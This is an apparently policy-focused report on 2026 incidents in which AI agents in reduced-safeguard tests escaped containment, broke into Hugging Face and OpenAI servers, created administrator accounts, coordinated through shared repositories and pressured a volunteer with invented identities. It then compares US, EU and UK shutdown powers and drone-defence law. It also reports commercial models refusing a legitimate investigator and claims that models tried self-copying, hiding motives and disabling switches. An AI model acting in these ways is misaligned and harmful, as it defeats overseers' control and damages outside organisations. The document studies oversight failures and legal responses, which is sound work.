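Hugging Face staff first gave the attack records to commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It reports that the analysis then took hours, where such work would usually take days. Hugging Face advises companies to have a suitable model ready in advance so that responders don't lose time to this problem during an emergency.

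The attack weakened before Hugging Face ended it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs stopped at the same moment, including those of every main coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. They don't know why, but the cause may have been a time limit, a technical fault, or someone at OpenAI ending a batch of tests for unrelated reasons. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because the agents had found little that would help them fool the scorer.

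Shutting down most of the agents, including their leaders, did not stop the rest from copying some of Hugging Face's private source code early on 13 July.

Cutting the agents off from Hugging Face did not stop them elsewhere. Between 13 and 19 July, they turned to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and tools that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package server.

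### How OpenAI stopped the agents

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, to ask as a customer whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alert flagged unusual activity on its package server at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. By 14:43 the agents had stolen credentials and read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of an underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account.

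If OpenAI's later 30-minute rule had applied to this alert, the runs would have stopped by about 13:03, before any of those three events, even if notification had taken the full half hour. Instead, the agents kept running during five hours of investigation. The comparison is rough, because the rule covers monitors that read the agents' reasoning and this alert came from an ordinary security tool.

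The response continued after the runs were stopped. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI blocked the test from starting again that day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the main model's family, and on 25 July the company ended all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

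That last shutdown came ten days after the alert, even though the company controlled the machines and could search them freely. Someone trying to disable an agent spread across several providers would have a harder search and should not treat the first report of a complete shutdown as final.

The connection to Hugging Face emerged almost by accident on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after an intrusion into its own systems. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

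### The UK test and other cases

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was much quicker to stop its agents, but not especially quick to notice that they were misbehaving. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some of the developers' safeguards. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused.

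This behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the exercise began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

The institute responded quickly partly because it had found an attack on an outside project, which left little room for doubt. OpenAI's responders in June had seen only misbehaviour inside the company. Detection involved some luck, because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and general security monitoring caught the agent only because it used Tor. An agent that used only ordinary web traffic might have continued for longer.

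In the Hugging Face case, the victim reported the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with a suspicion among some commentators, reported by the legal news service Out-Law, that the incidents were stunts to show off the developers' products.

Less is known about other cases. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

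The longest well-dated delay involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after OpenAI found out. Until then, the government could not have used any emergency power it had, because it did not know about the access.

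Anthropic also discovered breaches late. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

After a smaller breach in September, OpenAI moved to stop far more than the run that had gone wrong, which it had not done in June or early July. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

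### The intervals compared

The table splits each case into three intervals. "Not stated" marks an interval that the public accounts cited above do not give. The Hugging Face breach has two rows because the victim and the operator discovered it separately.

| Case and first act | First act to detection | Detection to stop | Stop to notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet, 26 May | A few days at most | Over a month, and then only a partial repair | 1 day, to the server software's maker |
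| OpenAI agents take over the package server, 26 June | About 1 day | 8 days | 1 day, to the same firm |
| Hugging Face breach, 11 July: response by Hugging Face | Not stated | Not stated; about 58 hours from first act to cut-off | 3 days, to the public |
| Hugging Face breach, 11 July: response by OpenAI | 8 days | 5.5 hours to begin; 10 days to the last known shutdown | About 1 day from the first stops, to Hugging Face |
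| UK AI Security Institute test, 25 July | About 3 days | Under 1 hour | Not stated; GitHub learned before publication |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | 6 to 11 weeks | Not stated | Not stated; 10 to 40 days after detection |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Not stated; disclosed 30 July | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | Not stated | Not stated | Within 5 days, to the public |

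The measured delay depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI began stopping its agents about 205 hours after the first leak at Hugging Face, and 199 of those hours passed before an alert detected the problem. That alert came 54 days after 26 May, when agents first wrote to Hugging Face's platform without permission.

The rows are also a biased sample because they include only agents that somebody eventually caught. An intrusion that nobody has noticed, or that a company has not disclosed, would probably have a longer interval than any listed here.

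### Watching, stopping and restarting

Judging by the public accounts, nobody in these cases deliberately left an agent running to learn from it. In May, people at OpenAI saw the signs but did not grasp their importance. In June, responders understood much of what was happening and judged that it could continue. The UK institute had nobody watching its exercise for three days. These cases therefore can't establish how long a careful observer should wait, but they show how easily an agent can run freely for days without anyone having chosen to let it.

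The 2026 incidents give little reason to keep an agent running to gather evidence. Investigators learned most of what they know from records. The copy of the message board that Wijk and colleagues studied dates from 20 July, after OpenAI had begun stopping the runs, and the agents' transcripts were just as available once the runs had stopped.

The repair of 5 July is the best evidence for watching agents longer before intervening. Responders removed the server's known weakness but missed the agents' habit of collaborating through it, and faced a new escape within two days. But OpenAI restarted the tests too soon, and could also have avoided the mistake by keeping them off while its staff read the messages on the server, whose storage they had preserved.

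Stopping the test on 27 June might not have been enough to prevent the breach. The agents escaped in July through a different flaw, and OpenAI had already begun training the model that led the attack. A pause in June would have worked only if it had lasted until someone understood the message board and dealt with it. OpenAI's new procedures are meant to settle who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and the rule on restarts may be the more valuable change.

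Conditions favoured the people responding. Most of the cases were tests that an AI developer or a government institute ran on its own machines, so stopping them required no court order or foreign government's consent and interrupted no service that customers relied on. OpenAI still needed more than eight days from the first leak at Hugging Face to stop its agents, which had taken control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Faster legal permission would have made no difference to that breach.

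The tests were also unusual because they ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers. Such incidents may therefore be much rarer in everyday use, but this finding does not measure how quickly anyone would notice one. A hospital or a mid-sized firm is likely to have weaker monitoring than OpenAI.

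It would also have to work out which company to contact. If Hugging Face had gone to court on 13 July to have the agents shut down, it could not have told the judge whose agents they were. OpenAI, the only company able to obey such an order, did not know until 20 July that the agents were its own.

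## Who may order a shutdown within one country

An operator that controls the computers its agent runs on can stop the agent without asking anyone. In Kauno diena's *Pasaulyje auga nerimas*, a Lithuanian article based on AFP interviews, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto describes a kill switch as the ability to end an agent's actions, which the operator can do by cutting off its computing power. This gets harder once the agent has permission to work outside its original environment. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, similarly considers a kill switch feasible for a centralised system that depends entirely on its operator, but much less so for decentralised arrangements in which AI programs control other software, files or machines.

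In the Brown University scenario, the firm that runs the hospital agent doesn't know anything is wrong, and the developer can't reach the firm's copy, so the shutdown is left to the data-centre company. Hosting contracts usually let the host suspend a customer for abuse, so the company may not need a court order. But it would have to believe a stranger's complaint about a customer who pays its bills, and the customer may sue if the complaint is wrong.

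If none of these companies acts, a public authority has to make one of them do so, or find a way around them.

### Why officials can't simply cut the power

Colgan and colleagues chose to study a moderately dangerous AI system on hardware that somebody has located. The law matters most in such a case, because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if an AI threatened civilisation. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could cut the system's power quickly without breaking the law.

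According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), electricity rules make no provision for an industrial site that needs urgent disconnection, or for a computer that acts on its own and harms people thousands of miles away. The main federal emergency power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, lets the Energy Secretary order temporary connections and deliveries of electricity, typically to prevent a blackout. Section 215A lets the Secretary order measures to protect the grid once the President has declared a grid security emergency. Section 215A might apply if the agent used its access to the utilities to attack the grid, but erasing patient records doesn't threaten the power supply.

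A utility also has little freedom to act on its own. It generally has a legal duty to serve its customers, and the usual grounds for disconnection, such as unpaid bills or unsafe wiring, don't apply to a data centre that pays on time and has safe wiring.

Even a valid shutdown order could fail. Colgan and colleagues identify five ways this could happen, including difficulty finding where the agent physically runs, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They also warn that an agent might compromise the computers people would use to carry out the order.

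Backup power alone could defeat the order in the hospital case. If the generators hold two days' fuel and the utility cut the supply at the agent's first harmful act, the agent would keep running until hour 48, just as it began copying itself to other countries. To stop it earlier, someone would have to enter the data centre and turn off the generators. Anyone with the authority to do that could turn off the agent's servers instead and spare the data centre's other customers.

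### Going to court

For these reasons, Colgan and colleagues regard the courts as the realistic option when companies won't act voluntarily. A judge can order the data-centre company to disconnect one customer, which is more precise than a power cut and less easily defeated by backup generators.

American courts can act quickly because Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal judge issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if sworn evidence shows immediate and irreparable injury. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. Applicants other than the federal government normally have to put up money to cover the other side's losses in case the order was a mistake. In April 2011, the Justice Department used a restraining order from a court in Connecticut to take over the Coreflood botnet's command servers and send infected computers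 a command to stop running the malware.

In the hospital timeline, the steps other than authorisation take 21 hours and the agent spreads after 48, so a court would have 27 hours to act. That seems achievable if government lawyers have a draft ready and know which judge to call, but it's much less likely if they first have to work out which law the agent's operator has broken. Heatmap News reports that an agent might copy itself before the court process ended.

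The applicants also need to know whom to name, because a restraining order binds the parties, their staff and others who knowingly act with them. If the agent turns out to have a second host, the lawyers will probably have to go back to the judge.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government acted much faster against Anthropic on 12 June 2026, using a power that Congress had created for other purposes. By one account, it gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

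The models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, had been on the market for only a few days. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order's ban on foreign nationals covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes an Anthropic statement that the ban applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

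Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the unpublished order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity the department believes may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends these "is-informed" letters to makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Nobody had used one so broadly before. The order barred foreigners everywhere from using the two models, which had previously faced no export restrictions.

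Such an order is hard to contest because the 2018 act exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary statutory rules on judicial review of federal agencies, though a company can still raise constitutional claims. The order had no public end date, and when Just Security analysed it, the department had not said what Anthropic must do to restore access.

An export order has a basic defect as a way to stop a rogue agent, because it restricts who may use a model but doesn't require anyone to shut the model down. Anthropic could presumably have kept both models running for its American staff. An agent that had escaped control on the company's servers might not have broken any export rule. In the hospital case, an order to the developer would have left the firm's licensed copy running.

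Americans also lost access, but only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig tells companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. If developers build such controls, the next order of this kind may cut off only foreigners.

Anthropic called the U.S. order to suspend access to Fable 5 a possible "misunderstanding" over minor security flaws that other companies' models share. According to DefenseMirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants the process set out in statute.

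### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a statutory process. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The breach drew attention to the bill but is very unlikely to have shaped its wording, because the draft on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion.

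#### Who gives the order, and to whom

The Secretary of Homeland Security would give the order, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement.

The order can go only to a "covered entity", a company that operates a covered AI system, offers it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Anyone who offers such a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

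The hospital agent would probably fall outside these definitions. The mid-sized firm that runs it is unlikely to earn $500 million from it, and the data-centre company rents out machines without operating the AI. The developer may well qualify, but it can't reach the agent. Read literally, the revenue test would also exempt a newly released model, because it earned nothing the year before. The Secretary must update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The updates could close these gaps, but they would also let the Secretary, who gives the orders, decide which companies must obey them.

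#### What triggers it

The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
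- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the shutdown order as a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but only one of the order's four triggers requires any harm. An agent that deletes a file against instructions while pursuing an unintended goal could meet the definition of the last trigger, so the threshold of ten deaths is almost redundant.

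The triggers are also late because the department could order nothing until an incident had occurred. A company may have to act sooner. Under the bill, when the Secretary writes the rules on shutdown capability, the department must consider graduated measures that would apply on evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. These include slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

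The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) doubts whether the power would cover the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The red-teaming exclusion might not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and agents on the open internet are no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have said that ExploitGym qualified. Most of the incidents that came to light in 2026 began in tests, so this exclusion may matter more than any of the four triggers.

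#### How fast it works

The bill sets no deadline in hours for stopping a system. After an order, the company must act "as soon as practicable" to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then check compliance by audit, remote data or inspection. These duties address the lost evidence and premature reports of success seen in earlier shutdowns.

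The Secretary can act at once, but a company has 15 days from becoming aware of an incident to tell the department, and the hospital agent spreads after 48 hours. If only the company knows about the problem, the Secretary's power is of little use until the report arrives.

#### Fines and review

A company that defies an order faces a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, against $2 million a day for other violations. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $20 million is about fifteen times what it earns from the system in a day. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from the system earns more than the maximum fine each day. The Secretary must also give notice and the chance of a hearing before imposing a penalty, so no fine will come during the emergency. To force compliance sooner, the Secretary can ask the Attorney General to bring a civil action in a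 federal district court, so an outright refusal would still end up before a judge.

The company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition counts as refused. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, if it files within 60 days. The Secretary must report the reasons for the order to Congress. The bill doesn't give the order an expiry date, so it limits the government less than a district judge's restraining order would, since that initially lasts no more than 14 days.

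On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. Otherwise he would have to introduce it again.

### Rival American proposals

Other members of Congress have divided the same power differently.

| Power | Who decides | When | What the decision covers |
|---|---|---|---|
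| Export controls (existing law) | Commerce Department | When it finds a risk that exports contribute to weapons development | Access by foreigners |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Systems of large commercial developers |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | On "imminent catastrophic risk" | A company's AI development |
| AI Emergency Button Act (bill) | The company | When the company chooses | Advanced models sold in the United States |
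| EU AI Act (existing law) | European Commission | Where "necessary and appropriate" | General-purpose models on the EU market |

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that a company that disobeys would face civil or criminal penalties. This trigger requires a graver danger than the Kill Switch Act does but allows the government to act before anyone is hurt. Because the power applies to development, it looks better suited to incidents that begin in a laboratory than to those involving a mid-sized firm's agent in a rented data centre.

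Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would leave the decision with the companies. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but would not let any official use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection defeats, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused, saying another study would cause further delay. The bill can still go through the ordinary committee process, although The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* calls it officially dead.

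Kennedy's design protects companies from officials but does not address a company that won't act. OpenAI already had a working shutdown switch on 27 June, but its staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

States can also make law on shutdowns. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A narrower state law, SB 53, followed in 2025. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it doesn't allow any official to order a shutdown. The recommendations of 18 November 2026 don't change that, since they bind nobody until the legislature acts on them. California's 24-hour rule would still help a federal official more than the Kill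 Switch Act's 15-day rule, because the official could learn of an incident in time to act.

Congress may limit what states can require. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a version that would override only less protective state laws, but a week later she had not published any bill text. Lieu says he would reject a bill that stops states from going further than the federal rules.

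### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, amendments proposed in both the House of Commons and the House of Lords would add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Because the bill extends cybersecurity regulation to large data centres, the power could apply to the company best placed to stop the hospital agent, a company the American bill leaves out. The amendments also provide for notice and a right to challenge an order in the High Court. They become law only if both Houses accept them.

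If officials must warn a company and wait for its reply before ordering a shutdown, the response takes longer, and an agent with access to the company's e-mail may read the warning. Serving notice together with the order would avoid both problems and still tell the company what it has to contest.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This is formally a request, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, equal to 30 days of the highest American penalty.

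Article 93 requires a measure to be "necessary and appropriate", but the Commission need not show death, damage or loss of control. The main limits on this power are procedural. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments. Before it takes a measure, it must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip this step in urgent cases. Two weeks is far too long for the hospital agent, so an emergency stop would depend on how readily the Commission, and later the EU's courts, accepted that the case was urgent.

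The AI Act also regulates products on the market and largely exempts research and testing before release, so the Commission could probably not have used Article 93 to stop a test like ExploitGym. Withdrawing a model stops further supply but does not affect copies that customers already run. A recall goes further, because the Act's definition of a recall for AI systems includes disabling a system that customers already have. For the hospital agent, though, the Commission would be asking a developer with no operational control over the copy to disable it.

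Of these measures, only the British amendments are naturally aimed at the company that owns the building. Colgan and colleagues make the related complaint that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

### The dispute over shutdown powers

#### Vague triggers

Rand Paul objected that the Emergency Button Act's open-ended mandate could affect AI throughout the economy, including search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. The Kill Switch Act's cost and revenue thresholds meet part of this objection by excluding nearly every hospital and small software company. But an order to shut down a large developer's model would also stop any doctor's software that runs on it.

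The thresholds also don't narrow the conditions for ordering a shutdown. Concealment and unintended goals are so hard to confirm that a company could easily dispute an order, and an official could easily find a pretext for one.

A narrower trigger could rest on things that investigators can check, such as repeated intrusions into other organisations or copies on machines that the operator doesn't control. But it would miss some cases, such as an agent that had only concealed its abilities and had not yet broken into anything, even though the agent would be easiest to stop at that stage.

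#### Political abuse

Critics of government shutdown powers can point to the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Just Security found no clear reason why the government had singled out the company when, by Anthropic's account, other models had the same weaknesses. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the government was targeting it. The order is secret, so outsiders cannot confirm or rule out that suspicion.

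The episode also supports passing a specific statute. Without one, a government that wants a model stopped will use whatever existing power it can find, and Just Security expects that Commerce may have to issue more one-off, private directives. The Kill Switch Act would at least require a determination that an incident had occurred and a report to Congress, and it would make review in an ordinary court possible.

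Those safeguards come late, because judges would see the case only after the model had been shut down, and a company that wins two months later has already lost its customers. Yet if an appeal suspended the order, a company could keep a dangerous system running just by filing one. A time limit on the order would reduce the harm in both cases. If an order lapsed after a few days unless a judge renewed it, officials could still act immediately on incomplete evidence, but they would soon have to justify the order to a judge.

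An official can also abuse the power by refusing to use it. WLRN reports that in September 2026 President Donald Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A Secretary who shared that view could lawfully decline to act on every incident, since under the Kill Switch Act the Secretary only "may" order action. Hospitals and other victims can go to court themselves, without depending on one official's opinion of the danger.

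#### Harm to services that depend on the model

Shutting down a model that serves thousands of companies also stops their work. Papernot expects that as AI spreads through institutions, withdrawing computing power will become harder to use as a kill switch, because legitimate functions will stop along with the dangerous one. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern, that a government order to someone else could halt a business's operations. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, thinks that talk of kill switches encourages a false belief that AI's main danger is a will of its own. In Kauno diena, he describes growing dependence on AI as a more concrete risk.

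The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* argues that the switch itself would cause the disaster. The concern has some merit. A mechanism that can turn off a widely used model at short notice is an obvious target for an attacker, and an error in it could disrupt hospitals and power companies at the same time. The risk depends on the design. A switch that requires two people in a secured room is harder to misuse than one that responds to a message from Washington, but it also takes longer to operate.

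The Kill Switch Act addresses some of the damage a shutdown could cause. The department must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and the Secretary's order must be proportionate. Companies would have to maintain, among other capabilities, the ability to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use. If the hospital agent had run on the developer's servers, such a suspension would have stopped it without affecting other customers. This is a strong reason to prefer narrow orders, but they work only if investigators know which account to suspend. An agent with credentials that nobody has listed could continue under another name.

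#### False security

A legal power to order a shutdown may also lead people to believe they have a working switch when they don't. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* points out that capable models can respond to the prospect of being switched off by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. It adds that models "have already been caught trying all three". An attempt in a test is weak evidence that a model would succeed against a prepared operator. But Papernot explains that if an AI were used to spread self-replicating malware, people would have to stop every copy at the same time, device by device.

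Thierry Poibeau, of France's national research centre CNRS, thinks the idea of a single off button for AI is misleading because nobody controls AI as a whole. He accepts that someone who controls the machines and services behind a particular system can turn it off. The American bills address particular systems, so his objection applies mainly to how politicians describe the bills.

Drills would show how well companies can shut their systems down. The Kill Switch Act requires companies to maintain the capability to stop a system, but it provides for an audit only after an order. A yearly exercise could measure how long a shutdown takes, which customers lose service, and whether the people with authority can be reached outside working hours. It could include the data-centre company and a judge as well as the developer. An exercise on known machines can't show whether responders would find hidden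 copies, but it would provide a measured figure to replace the invented one-hour execution step in the hospital timeline.

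## Who may use force against drones and uncrewed vessels

An American police officer with the right training can decide to bring down a drone heading for a football stadium without asking a judge or a minister. No official has a comparable power over the hospital agent, partly because legislators have had longer to deal with drones. Congress passed its first law on destroying them in 2016, and legislators have been widening such powers ever since.

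### American law on drones

Destroying a drone is normally a crime in the United States because the federal law against wrecking aircraft can also protect drones. Taking over a drone's controls may break the laws on computer intrusion and wiretapping. Two sections of the U.S. Code, both titled *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, exempt particular officials from these laws. Section 130i of Title 10 covers the armed forces, and section 124n of Title 6 covers civilian agencies.

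Both sections list the same six steps. Officials may detect and track a drone, including by intercepting its control signals. They may warn its operator, disrupt its controls (by jamming, for example), take control of it, confiscate it, or use reasonable force to damage or destroy it. They don't need the operator's consent.

| Who may act | What they may protect | What they must find | Who decides |
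|---|---|---|---|
| US armed forces, Defense Department civilians and contractors | Sites in the United States tied to listed military missions | A threat, as the Defense Secretary defines it | The Secretary, or people the Secretary authorises |
| US Homeland Security and Justice Departments | Mainly "covered" facilities and assets | A credible threat, or a need to enforce the law or protect the public | Personnel whom the department authorises |
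| US state, local and tribal police and prison agencies | People, facilities, large gatherings, critical infrastructure, prisons | A credible threat from this particular drone, now | The certified officer closest to the situation |
| German armed forces helping a federal state | Human life and critical installations | A present danger of catastrophic scale that only force can avert | The Defence Ministry, or an officer to whom it delegates |

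The military's power to use force covers only sites that the Defense Secretary identifies through a risk assessment. A site can qualify by serving one of eleven kinds of mission, such as nuclear deterrence, missile defence or protecting the President. Other bases can qualify if the public has no free access to them and the Secretary certifies that they are critical to national defence. The power expires at the end of 2030.

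In Senate testimony, Donohue (2025) described the 2018 law as a temporary grant of the civilian power to two departments, Justice and Homeland Security. The SAFER SKIES Act, which the President signed on 18 December 2025, extended that power to state and local police and to prison agencies. These agencies can protect any place in the categories above without waiting for the federal government to designate it.

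Detailed rules for these local agencies were in force by July 2026. The Department of Homeland Security's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* requires two decisions. A senior official approves the operation beforehand, choosing the place and the equipment from an authorised list. During the operation, a certified officer decides whether a drone is a credible threat, and reports the reasons afterwards. The official who approved the operation can't also operate the jammer.

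A credible threat means that a reasonable person with the officer's training would see an "articulable risk", one the officer can put into words. Relevant signs include flying in restricted airspace, ignoring warnings, dodging, or carrying an unusual attachment. The standard is low, and one strong sign can meet it. But past flights at the same spot are not enough alone, because the officer needs a present sign that this drone is dangerous. Activity protected by the First Amendment, which could include filming a protest, doesn't count.

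The officer must also use the least disruptive method that works and, if time and equipment permit, warn the pilot first. If falling debris or jamming would endanger the public more than the drone does, the officer must leave the drone alone. The officer is therefore trusted to judge the danger of acting as well as the danger of waiting. This is sensible, because a senior official in an office can't see who is under the drone.

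### Germany's new law and the 2006 ruling

Germany has moved more cautiously. According to the Bundestag's research service, its armed forces could already use weapons to defend their own bases against drones, and could shoot down a foreign state's military drone as an act of national defence. But when helping a federal state's police, they could only divert an aircraft, force it to land, threaten to shoot or fire warning shots. The Defence Minister also had to consult the Interior Minister first. The federal government called that procedure relatively time-consuming in its bill to change this, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025).

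The Bundestag adopted the *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026) unchanged on 26 February. The upper house let it pass on 6 March, according to Stemmler's *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik* (2026). The armed forces may now use weapons or jammers against a drone to prevent an especially grave accident. The government interprets this to mean that the circumstances must suggest that someone intends to use the drone against human life or a critical installation, and that force must be the only way to stop it.

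The affected state still has to ask for help, but the Defence Ministry decides alone and can delegate the decision, for instance to the head of the air force. It must tell the Interior Ministry immediately.

The law does less to speed up the soldiers' arrival. The government concedes in its explanation that the armed forces keep no units on standby for such requests, except at some major events. Soldiers with a jammer might therefore already be in place at a summit, but probably not at a gas terminal on an ordinary day. Table.Media's *German Bundestag wants to involve critical infrastructure operators more closely in drone defense* (2026) reports that members of the Bundestag have asked the government to let operators of critical infrastructure act against drones themselves. This would allow decisions to be made on site, but it would also mean private companies using jammers.

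The Constitutional Court set a second limit on delegation in 2013, when it held that only the federal cabinet as a whole can order the armed forces to help in a disaster that threatens more than one state, even in an emergency. A drone can cross a state border in minutes, and a cabinet can hardly meet that quickly. The new law changes the procedure only for dangers within a single state.

#### Why the ruling on hijacked aircraft doesn't settle the matter

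After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the Defence Minister order the air force to shoot down a plane that somebody intended to use against people on the ground. The Constitutional Court struck down the law on 15 February 2006, in the best-known German decision on shooting down aircraft.

The court's central reason was human dignity. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane are themselves victims, and by killing them to save others, the state would treat them as mere objects. The court did not accept the argument that they were going to die anyway. Nor did the numbers matter, so shooting down a plane with two hundred passengers would be unlawful even if it saved thousands of people.

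An uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard for the state to treat in this way. The court itself found no violation of the right to life or of dignity in shooting down an aircraft that is uncrewed or carries only the attackers. It still struck down the whole provision, because it held that the constitution didn't let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief. This reason did apply to drones, but in 2012 the full court largely removed it by permitting such weapons in exceptional situations of catastrophic scale, which is why the new law has such a high threshold.

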